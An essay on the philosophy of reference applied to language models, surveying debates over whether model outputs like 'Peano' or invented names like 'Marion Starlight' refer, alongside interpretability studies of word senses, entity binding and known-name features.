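Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch that the names models use refer, but rejects his reasons. He thinks Koch overlooked the possibility that speakers need an intention each time they use a name, even if they are unaware of it. If someone has mentioned Obama several times and we ask whether she meant a particular person, she will presumably say yes. If she insisted that she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had been referring to the former president, even though she never intended to use the name differently from other people.

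Green mainly objects to the phrase "in just the same way". Models learn words by building vectors from statistics, which does not appear to be how people learn them. Models also can't do everything people do with words. The training text may include a person describing a beach ball in front of her as red, apologising, or giving a warning. A model without senses cannot see a ball and describe it, and it may be unable to apologise or warn.

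In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025), Koch replies that his claim was about developers' aim in building models, which is to imitate human usage as closely as possible, and that a very different mechanism can achieve this. He also points out that people who cannot perceive a thing, or cannot perform certain speech acts, can still use names. Both replies seem correct. The main point of the causal theory was that a speaker need not be able to recognise what she names, so a model's inability to see is no special obstacle.

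Green prefers to start from J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts. Austin called merely uttering words of a language a phatic act, and distinguished it from uttering them with understanding or using them to assert, promise or warn. Green could perform a phatic act by saying "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, provided that he was sensitive to its grammar, for instance to the first word being a noun and the second a verb. "Mbwa" would still refer to dogs, and he might say something true without knowing what he had said. If dust settled on the floor in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar had nothing to do with how the pattern arose.

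Models have considerable grammatical competence, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry the usual meanings. This approach has the advantage of applying to every kind of word. Nobody introduced "all", "not" or "might" by pointing at something and naming it, so a theory based on naming explains little about them. When a name has several bearers, Green thinks a model's use of it may be ambiguous, as "Aristotle" is between the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A nearby mention of Jackie Onassis will often make clear which one the name refers to, and sometimes there will be no fact of the matter, as with human speech.

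Koch objects that phatic acts need intentions too. Austin wrote that the speaker utters words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean that she intends them to belong to it. If a competent English speaker coughs and the noise happens to sound just like "go", she hasn't said "go". In Searle's example, an American soldier captured by Italian troops tries to pass for a German by reciting a line of German poetry he doesn't understand. He performs a phatic act only if he intends to produce a German sentence.

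Koch also argues that grammatical competence cannot connect a name to anyone in particular. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have that name, he has not referred to that person, even though his grammar is flawless.

The made-up name is a serious problem for Green. He could answer that Koch uttered only a sound that matches an existing word, not the word itself. But to explain the difference, he would have to appeal to where the sound came from, which brings back the chain of uses he wanted to do without. Koch's point about intentions is less convincing, because he has already argued that a model's design can replace an intention in meeting Kripke's condition. A cough resembles "go" by accident, but a model writes "go" because developers trained it on English. If design can replace intention for Kripke's condition, it is hard to see why it can't for Austin's.

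### Other people's intentions

Another possibility is that a word needs an intention behind it, but not necessarily the intention of whoever or whatever produces it. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler describes sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. Both receive automatic messages from their bank addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either man. Wheeler meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and that intention, together with the shared purposes of the bank and its customers, makes "Samuel" refer to him in his messages.

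Wheeler doesn't think that ChatGPT's names refer in this way or belong to chains of the kind Koch describes. In his view, training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. Someone could similarly count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, and what they meant would be irrelevant to the count. Wheeler thinks that the outputs have meaning because the designers intended to build something that gives true answers, and succeeded. The thermostat in his example has no intentions, but it displays a truth when it gives the temperature as 70.3 degrees, because its makers designed it to do that.

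Wheeler cites ChatGPT's own output as part of his evidence that it does not work as Koch says. He recognises that ChatGPT has no insight into its own workings and was repeating public descriptions of models. Those descriptions are accurate, but they don't settle the philosophical question of whether learning from word statistics can continue a practice of using a name. The comparison with counting is also poor, because the count would be the same whomever the books were about, whereas what a model writes after "Peano" depends on what people wrote about Peano.

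The designers' intentions are too general to determine whom a name refers to. No engineer at OpenAI had in mind most of the people ChatGPT can name. A thermostat's sensor links its display to the temperature of one room, but a text model has only text to link a name to a person. Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT treats names roughly as descriptions, much as Searle thought people do. But this makes Kripke's counterexamples relevant again. If a model had learned only that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, its word "Peano" would then refer to Gödel. Wheeler does accept that the training text matters. He thinks, and Koch could agree, that a copy of ChatGPT that came together by chance, without any training on what people wrote, would not be stating truths.

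Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that philosophers should ask whether a model's outputs meet the conditions for meaningful language, rather than whether its internal states meet the conditions for being about something, as thoughts are, which is what many of them ask. The conditions for language may be easier to meet because words belong to a system that already exists. Even if setting up a linguistic convention required intentions, it wouldn't follow that everyone who later uses the convention must have them.

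He tries out two theories. The first comes from Gareth Evans, who held that every name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. Some people, whom Evans called producers, can recognise the bearer and add information from their own dealings with it. Others, the consumers, rely on what the producers supply. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and consumers refer to its bearer just as fully as producers do. Grindrod regards models as consumers of every name they use. This explains what the sceptics were right about, since models depend entirely on people for the connection between names and their bearers. (A model that also processes images might be able to do some of a producer's work.)

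Grindrod cites two kinds of evidence that models have absorbed the relevant information. Models answer questions flexibly, and in tests, earlier models such as BERT and GPT-2 sorted names by type. For example, a model given "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" has to identify a person, a place and an organisation. These tests are weaker evidence than the answers to questions, because a system could recognise "Barbara" as a person's name without having any information about a particular Barbara.

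However, Evans required a speaker to show an intention to take part in one naming practice rather than another, mainly because many names belong to more than one practice. Grindrod leaves this requirement out. As a substitute, he mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what happens after a word is uttered can help determine its reference. For example, if a text about "Aristotle" goes on to discuss oil tankers, the name may have referred to Aristotle Onassis all along.

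Grindrod takes his other theory from Ruth Millikan, who explains the meaning of words by their function. People keep reproducing a word because its effects are useful to both speakers and hearers, so each new use descends from earlier ones. A use gets its meaning from this history, whatever is going on in the speaker's mind. An ant's trail has no such history, but according to Grindrod a model's words do, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons why people used a word where they did. He denies this of a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous one, because its analysis is too shallow to capture those reasons. It is not clear that Millikan's theory supports this distinction, since even a bigram model prints "Peano" only because people found the name useful and kept writing it.

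Pepp argued in her paper on names that reference depends on the speaker's thought, and has since written *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). In a talk entitled *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she distinguishes the meaning that speakers give their words through beliefs and intentions from the meaning that words have because they belong to a language. She calls theories of the first kind "subjectivist" and theories of the second "consumerist". She argues that human language has both kinds of meaning, that models' output has only the second, and that people who think models' meaning is an illusion have attended only to the first. This fits well with the distinction between speaker reference and semantic reference, since a model could have semantic reference without speaker reference.

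Cappelen and Dever go further than any of these philosophers. They think that theories of reference describe the human case in unnecessary detail, and that we should remove the features peculiar to humans before applying a theory to machines. They call this de-anthropocentrising. They adapt Evans's proposal about dominant causal sources, which concerned the information in people's beliefs. In their version, as described by its critics Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the system needs no beliefs or intentions. It keeps something like a file for each name, and the name refers to the main source of the information in its file, even if most of that information is false.

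Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a file has to contain information *about* someone, and they doubt that a model's vectors do. If the vectors carry no information about the world, they are only causally connected to it, and most effects do not represent their causes. It is fair to require this information of Cappelen and Dever, whose theory relies on it being stored, but the objection is weaker against Koch, who requires only that a word have the right history.

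### "A bat is stuck in the window"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the opposite conclusion, that everything a language model writes is strictly meaningless. They argue that an output needs certain intentions behind it to have a literal meaning, and that models cannot have such intentions. They begin with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", which could be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. In their view, its meaning on a given occasion depends on what the speaker intended.

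Suppose that Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about one. Her remark would be true if "bat" meant a baseball bat, but most people would probably judge it false. This suggests that her intention determined what the word meant, even though the circumstances favoured the other sense.

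Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow one exception. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which sort of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. Her word "bat" then means whatever the first speaker meant by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such cases are rare among people. Such cases may be much more common in conversations with chatbots, which constantly reuse words from the user's question. But the exception covers a model's words only if the model can defer to the user, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that deferring also takes an intention.

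Pronouns raise the same difficulty. In "Sita told David a joke. He laughed uncontrollably", the word "he" probably refers to David, but a speaker could be pointing at another man. A chatbot cannot point, but even if its pronouns always refer to someone already mentioned, there are several ways to read "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will think that Maya was wearing her own glasses. If they know that Sita can't see far without hers, they will think that Sita was wearing them, and with a suitable story either woman could be wearing the other's. Adjectives can be just as indefinite. A boy of five who is 130 centimetres tall is quite tall for his age and quite short for a human being, and the speaker's intention normally settles which comparison is relevant.

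These examples show that a speaker's intention can decide between interpretations, and Sita's mistake suggests that it can even override the context. But they leave open whether something else could decide when there is no such intention. Grindrod similarly suggests at the end of his paper that intentions may be one route to meaning and that models take another. If a chatbot has just written that Sita needs her red glasses to see into the distance, that may be enough to make "she" refer to Sita.

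A sentence can be ambiguous and still have meaning. If nothing is stuck in the window, "A bat is stuck in the window" is false whether "bat" means the animal or the club, and we can say so without knowing which sense applies. Many words, such as "Peano", also rarely leave a reader with two serious candidates for what they refer to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore offer an argument meant to cover every word. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and the same marks would mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. A community's conventions narrow these down, but a speaker still has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. She can't make a word mean whatever she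 likes, since in Toronto she would have no reason to expect anyone to think of a car. But they argue that without an intention that selects a language, her words would mean nothing in particular.

The attitudes Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of speakers are implicit, so people don't have to think about conventions whenever they speak. Sita understands both senses of "bat" because she has two concepts, one for each. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say the sentence, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal and doesn't need a further thought about what she means.

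They give several reasons for denying that models have even this much. Tokens are often fragments that are not units of meaning. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that a language model can register that its vectors stand for words. Models are trained only to predict tokens, and because tokens are selected partly at random, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which subway line to take, but they say a model has no memories of the subway, only stored information about token sequences.

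Some of these reasons are weak. A nerve cell cannot register whether its signals began in an eye or an ear, but we don't conclude that a person's brain states have no content. A system can also learn to do much more than its training directly rewards. Describing how a model works does not settle whether its stored information is about trains or only about the word "train".

The general argument also depends on the claim that only an intention can select a language. Koch, Grindrod and Wheeler all offer alternatives, in which a word's ancestry or the system's purpose selects the language. A model's "Peano" comes from English and Italian text about Peano, not from any of the infinitely many languages that nobody has spoken. These alternatives exclude most possible interpretations, but they are less helpful with "bat" and "boot", where both candidates are established uses and occur in the training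 text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that people can still learn things from chatbots because readers supply an "ersatz" meaning, treating the output as if a competent speaker had written it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader assumes that "bat" means the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in the chatbot's answer. This is hard to believe, because the model is very unlikely to have given that answer if the only bats people had written about were baseball bats.

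### Can activations tell the two senses apart?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions makes part of their argument testable. On their account, Sita means the animal because one of her two concepts led her to speak. A model might do something similar if it had a different internal state for each sense of "bat" and one of these states led it to write the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whatever the word means, but as with "Muhammad", this is true only until later layers mix in the context.

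As Grindrod describes the mixing, each layer of a transformer replaces the vector for a word with a weighted sum of the vectors around it. Leaving out some details, if x_i is the current vector for word i, the new one is the sum over words j of a_ij V x_j. The weight a_ij depends on the dot product of Q x_i and K x_j, which measures how well the two match, and the weights for each word add up to one. Q, K and V are matrices that the model learns in training. The calculation runs many times in each layer, and there are many layers, so "bat" soon has different activations in passages about caves and passages about baseball.

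Reif, Yuan, Wattenberg and colleagues measured the effect in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). They took sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and averaged BERT's activations for each sense. To classify a word in a new sentence, they chose the sense whose average was nearest to the word's activation. This method agreed with the human labels more often than the best specialised systems of the time did. When they joined a sentence to another that used the same word in a different sense, the word's activation tended to move towards that other sense.

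Grindrod reports that Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained a probe, a small classifier, on BERT's activations and found that it could identify which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. So BERT's activations also carry information about who a pronoun such as "she" is likely to refer to.

These results refute the claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes the two bats, but they do not show that the model has anything like Sita's intention, partly because BERT was reading sentences that people had written. When a chatbot writes "bat", the word comes from the activation at the *previous* token, and the model computes an activation for "bat" only after the program has picked the word. Sita's concept came before the word and caused her to speak. Better evidence would be a state that favoured the animal before the word appeared, and an experiment in which changing that state changed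 what the model went on to write.

Even then, the activations for one sense might stand for flying mammals, or they might only reflect the presence of nearby words like "cave" and "wings". The experiment with joined sentences gives some support to the second interpretation, because an irrelevant neighbouring sentence shifted the activation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a concept that means the animal, and the separation of senses is at most correlated with having one.

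Koch's and Grindrod's theories require less. On these theories, both senses of "bat" already exist in the language, and people's past uses have fixed what each refers to. A particular use only needs to be connected with one sense rather than the other. An internal state could make that connection without itself being about bats, provided that it came from training on texts about the animals and led the model to continue as people do when they write about them. On a theory of this kind, separate activations for the two senses provide much of what is needed to solve the problem of ambiguity, though the evidence so far comes mainly from a model that reads text rather than writing it.

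## Can a model refer with a name it has just made up?

If a model's "Peano" refers to the mathematician, it does so because people used the name for him before the model did. When a model makes up a name, there are no earlier uses from which it can inherit a referent.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use invented names to test the view that language models are a "cultural technology". On this view, which the psychologist Alison Gopnik has defended, a model passes on what people have written, as a printing press or a library does, without contributing ideas of its own. Lederman and Mahowald call their version "bibliotechnism" and add the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

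They distinguish basic from derivative reference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name she writes has basic reference. The same name in a printed copy of her book has derivative reference, because it refers to the poet only through what she wrote. By definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference. So if bibliotechnism is true, a model's words refer derivatively or not at all.

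### From the photocopier to the language model

Even a copy that nobody meant to make refers to the poet, as when a page of the biography blows into a faulty photocopier.

A unigram model copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, just as a photocopied "Shakespeare" does. Its sentences are nearly always gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald judge that even if it printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words would have come together by accident. A bigram model might print "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". Lederman and Mahowald think some of its short phrases may have meaning but its longer sentences probably do not, since nothing connects the words at one end with those at the other.

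A new sentence can inherit its meaning if the process that produces it combines words in the right way. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data, reliably preserving the sentence's structure. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. Preserving grammar is not always enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald therefore appeal to intelligibility, where a string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. They argue that modern models are causally sensitive to the intelligibility of their training text, because they overwhelmingly write intelligible sentences and would write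 gibberish if trained on it.

This explains how a model's new sentences, including false ones, can have derivative meaning. Less is needed for a name to refer, since even the unigram model's names do. But a modern model doesn't copy a name from any single inscription, so when many people share a name, such as "Muhammad", the context has to help determine which of them it refers to.

### Marion Starlight

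Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight". According to GPT-4, Starlight was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was important in the Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety, became paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. But if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in its training data had used that name for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses, as "Shakespeare" does.

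In their other example, a model draws a picture with keyboard characters, names parts of it, and then describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to these parts before, under any name, because the picture did not exist. They cite earlier experiments to argue that models can do this.

"Marion Starlight" might still have inherited its reference from a different name. When software anonymises court records by replacing a defendant's name with an invented one, the invented name refers to the defendant. GPT-4 may have done something similar with what it had learned from texts about Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald regard the picture as the more powerful example because this explanation doesn't work for it.

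### Where a human intention might come in

If models have no intentions, perhaps the new names depend on someone else's, such as those of the people who rate a model's answers during training. Lederman and Mahowald summarise the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière as thinking that these raters connect a model's words to the world by holding the words to a standard of truth. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this training also write apparently meaningful text. They expect that such models could do the renaming task well enough, but have not tested this.

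The name might also get its meaning from the model's makers, since a thermometer's makers can give meaning even to a reading that nobody has thought of. But suppose that one team builds a model to calculate how probable sentences are, and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. On this view, only the chatbot's text would be meaningful, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd. Externalists may find it less odd, given cases like Twin Earth.

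The person who writes the prompt might intend the new name to refer to whoever best fits the model's text. To rule this out, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that feeds random strings to a model, one of which happens to match their prompt word for word. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, though it is hard to have a firm opinion about such a case. They also hold that a randomly generated sentence means nothing, so the model in their example has not been instructed to rename anyone, and it is unclear why its answer should count as renaming Robespierre.

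The remaining possibility is that meaning depends on the reader. Cappelen and Dever proposed that a text means whatever would give its interpreters the most knowledge, and Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option for a defender of bibliotechnism. The theory correctly excludes words that the wind happens to write in sand, since nobody can learn anything from them. But it would wrongly include the croaks of frogs that had evolved to make a sound like the English word "rain" only on nights before rain. Listeners could learn about the next day's weather from the croaks, but the frogs would not be speaking English. A defender could add that the sounds or marks must descend from people's use of language, which would exclude the frogs but not the models. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the theory may be repairable.

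### Do invented names show that models have intentions?

The problem disappears if models have intentions of their own. Lederman and Mahowald interpret Kripke as holding that a person who introduces a name intends it to refer to a particular thing. If GPT-4 had intentions, it could have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre.

Lederman and Mahowald support this suggestion with interpretationism, and they apply its test to beliefs and desires too. On their view, a model has these if attributing them explains its behaviour well, whether or not it is conscious. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, applies in many circumstances, and is easy to use. We can predict a good deal about a friend from her desire for coffee, but attributing a desire to a falling apple doesn't help us predict its fall once we know about gravity. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of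 French history, the model will probably write that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. This is much easier to predict by assuming that the model believes what it was told than by studying its weights. Attributing beliefs can also help when the model makes something up. If it adds without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that invented names provide "some evidence" that models have intentions. Even this may be too strong. If interpretationism is true, models' success at ordinary tasks already supports attributing beliefs and intentions to them, so invented names add little. Otherwise, someone who denies that models have intentions can look for another explanation of the names. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who simply denies that invented names refer.

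Interpretationism also suggests a test. Suppose we stop GPT-4 after its first sentence about Marion Starlight and have it finish the game a hundred times, revealing the answer each time. If it always names Robespierre, it is useful to say that it intended to refer to him from the start. If it sometimes names Danton, it probably had no settled intention when it introduced the name. The answer could well vary, because the program picks tokens partly at random and GPT-4 did not write down its choice before it began. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If "Robespierre" appears in that reasoning, the invented name can take its reference from that ordinary name.

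### Reference fixed by a description

Kripke accepted that people can introduce a name with a description, as Le Verrier may have done with "Neptune". His counterexamples to the description theory mostly concern people who learn a name after someone else has introduced it. "Marion Starlight" might therefore refer to whoever fits the description in GPT-4's text, whether or not GPT-4 intended anything. Wheeler suggests in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that models treat names roughly as descriptions. This is more plausible for invented names than for "Peano".

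Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, defend a similar explanation. They imagine a friend playing the same game who means to describe the politician Paul Barras but misremembers her French history and gives much the same facts about Marion Starlight. They think her text is still about Robespierre. In their version of the picture example, a friend draws a cockerel and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", although he had meant to name them the other way round. Stone and Stojnić think "Ted" still refers to the cockerel. They hold that a new name gets its reference from the circumstances in which someone introduces it and from linguistic conventions for introducing names, and that neither people nor models need a further intention.

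The picture example is convincing because the friend's sentence assigns the names using the words "rooster" and "croaker", whose meanings a model can inherit from its training text. The Barras example is less convincing. If the friend ends the game by announcing that Marion Starlight was Barras, the other players will probably tell her she got her facts wrong, because Barras helped overthrow Robespierre and outlived him by 35 years. They are less likely to say she was talking about Robespierre all along.

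A description may also fit more than one person. Much of what GPT-4 wrote about Marion Starlight is also true of Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who served with Robespierre on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, the reason is probably that GPT-4's sentences drew mainly on texts about Robespierre. The description and the source of the information can together explain the reference, with no need for an intention. If they do not single out one person, the name may not refer to anyone.

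### How a model keeps a name attached to its bearer

An invented name is useful only if the model keeps using it for the same thing. If "Ted" refers to the rooster in one sentence, it should not refer to the frog in the next. The pairing is new, so training cannot have stored it in the weights. The model must represent it in its activations, which researchers call binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, tracks which entities in a text go together. They gave the model short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model marks Alice and France with one tag and Bob and Thailand with another, and answers by finding the country whose tag matches the person's. Each tag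 is a vector that the model adds to an activation. The activation for person e in pair k is f(e) + b(k), where f(e) depends only on the person and b(k) only on the pair. The country's activation is a similar sum with its own two terms.

To test this, they averaged the difference between the activations for the second country and the first over 500 samples. The parts specific to each country should cancel out, leaving b(2) − b(1). They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags. The model then answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they swapped the tags on both the people and the countries, so that the original pairs matched again, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had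 almost no effect.

The tags also worked across tasks. With three pairs, vectors taken from texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the question about cities, where guessing would give about 33%. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound things differently.

Longer lists were more complicated. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups. In a simplified example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model is asked what Tim loves. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token with one from another text, in which the question was about Ann, who came second in the list and loved pie. If the activation carries a position, the model should answer "jam", which is second in the original list. If it carries Ann's name, the answer should be "ale".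 If it carries a pointer to the answer itself, the answer should be "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use all three signals. Position dominated at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of one small model's answers. A formula combining the three signals matched that model's actual probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability.

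*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) examines how attention, the mechanism that mixes information between tokens, retrieves these pairings. It separates the signals for position and name within the vectors that attention compares. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a related finding that Llama-3-70B, when asked what a character believes about an object, follows a pointer back to the relevant part of the story and reads the information again.

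*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers gave pictured objects nonsense names in prompts to models that process images. The models used the new names most often for unfamiliar objects and least often for objects that already had ordinary names. Psychologists have found a similar tendency in people learning words.

Binding can explain how "Marion Starlight" stays attached to one set of facts, but not how the name comes to refer to a person. The mechanism also works for "Alice" in Feng and Steinhardt's texts, even though that name doesn't refer to anyone in particular.

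### Names for nothing

After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing another planet, which became known as Vulcan, but this planet did not exist. According to the description theory, "Vulcan" is empty because nothing fits the description. According to the causal theory, it is empty because the chain of uses goes back to a mistake and not to a planet. Some of a model's internal features register that a name is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar name can still refer to something.

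An empty name does not acquire a bearer, no matter how often people or models repeat it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examines names that models overuse in stories, including "Elara" and "Elias Thorne". If two models each write a story about an Elias Thorne, there is still no such man, and the stories are probably not about the same character.

Empty names are a problem for Mill's view of names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his followers hold that a name's meaning is its bearer, but "Vulcan does not exist" seems both meaningful and true. Some philosophers hold that such names do refer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reference* cites four of them, including Peter van Inwagen and Nathan Salmon. On one view of this kind, a name in a novel refers to a fictional character, a real but abstract thing that came into existence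 with the story. If that is right, "Elias Thorne" might refer to a character, provided that a model can create one without intending to.

Fabricated citations are a more serious problem, because readers expect them to refer to real papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against bibliographic databases. Some references failed to match even before chatbots existed, mostly because of formatting errors and database gaps, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. They estimated that the four collections they studied would contain 146,932 fabricated references from 2025 alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that found fabricated references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

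Counts of fabricated references are easy to get wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a rate of 17% in surveys of AI research. The corrected figure for 50 recent surveys is about 0.14%, because most of the apparent fabrications came from errors in extracting and classifying the references.

The fabrications that remained combined real bibliographic details into papers that do not exist. In such a citation, the names of the author and journal may refer to a real researcher and a real journal, while the title refers to nothing. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than those in other references to match a real researcher's profile, so some of the people are invented too. As Stone and Stojnić point out, criticising a chatbot for making up sources presupposes that its other citations could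 refer to real sources.

If a model has learned about a real paper and slightly garbles its title, the citation arguably still refers to that paper, much as people who wrongly credit Einstein with inventing the atomic bomb still refer to Einstein. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by accepting titles with small differences in spelling. If the model instead makes up a plausible title that belongs to no paper, the citation refers to nothing when the model writes it, even if someone later publishes a paper with exactly that title.

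## Can a model refer to something it knows nothing about or is wrong about?

In Kripke's cases, people refer to Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, and to Einstein while believing something false about him. If the causal theory applies to models, a model's names should also keep their reference when the associated information is missing or wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models refer, but ignorance is not their reason. They point out that a person can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature. Luke's case therefore shows that he can refer to Peano without information about him, but it leaves open whether he needs an intention to do so.

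Kripke had to imagine people whose only information about Gödel was false. Researchers can measure how much information a model associates with a name, and they can replace true information with false and see what changes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signs that a model has information about what a name refers to. They took names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, on facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest.

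They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few directions called features, and recorded how often each feature was active on the last token of a name. To find features for known names, they measured how much more often each feature was active on known names than on unknown ones, and they did the reverse to find features for unknown names. The best features came from the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of thing. One feature for known names was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names was active on "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". In ordinary web text, the features' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable a token was, which suggests that the difference wasn't just due to famous names being easier to predict token by token.

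The features also affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown things. When they added the unknown-name direction to its activations, it declined to answer nearly every time, and the same change made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the unknown-name direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the activation. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model, and in Llama 3.1 8B adding the known-name direction did not reduce refusals.

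In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of him. The features that lead to this kind of refusal appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something, and features for unfamiliar names add to their effect. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated features for known people and known answers. These suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "Basketball".

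When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

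These features don't show whether a name refers to anything, because the features for unfamiliar names are active on names with bearers as well as names without them. They were active when the Anthropic researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their own team. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of them in the smaller Gemma model and on 76% in Llama.

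The songs differ from Batson in that, if a title is really new, no chain of uses connects it to the model through training. The model can then refer to the song only by taking over the reference of the title in the user's message. The song's date is a reason to doubt that the model had linguistic contact with it before the conversation, but the feature is not, because it does not distinguish a new song from an old and obscure one.

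Leo Barnhorst was a real basketball player, but the smaller Gemma model has so little information about him that his name counts as unknown. When asked where he was born, its chat version answers Berlin. We can call this answer wrong only if we take "Leo Barnhorst" in it to refer to Barnhorst. A sceptic can reply that the reference comes from the person judging the answer, but would then have to say the same about the model's correct answers about LeBron James. The difference between the two cases is how much information the model has.

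A model can also recognise a name and say something false about the person. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for known people were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer. The model had apparently recognised Karpathy's name but lacked the fact it needed. Its answer was still about Karpathy, for the same reason that Luke's message is about Peano.

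### The reversal curse

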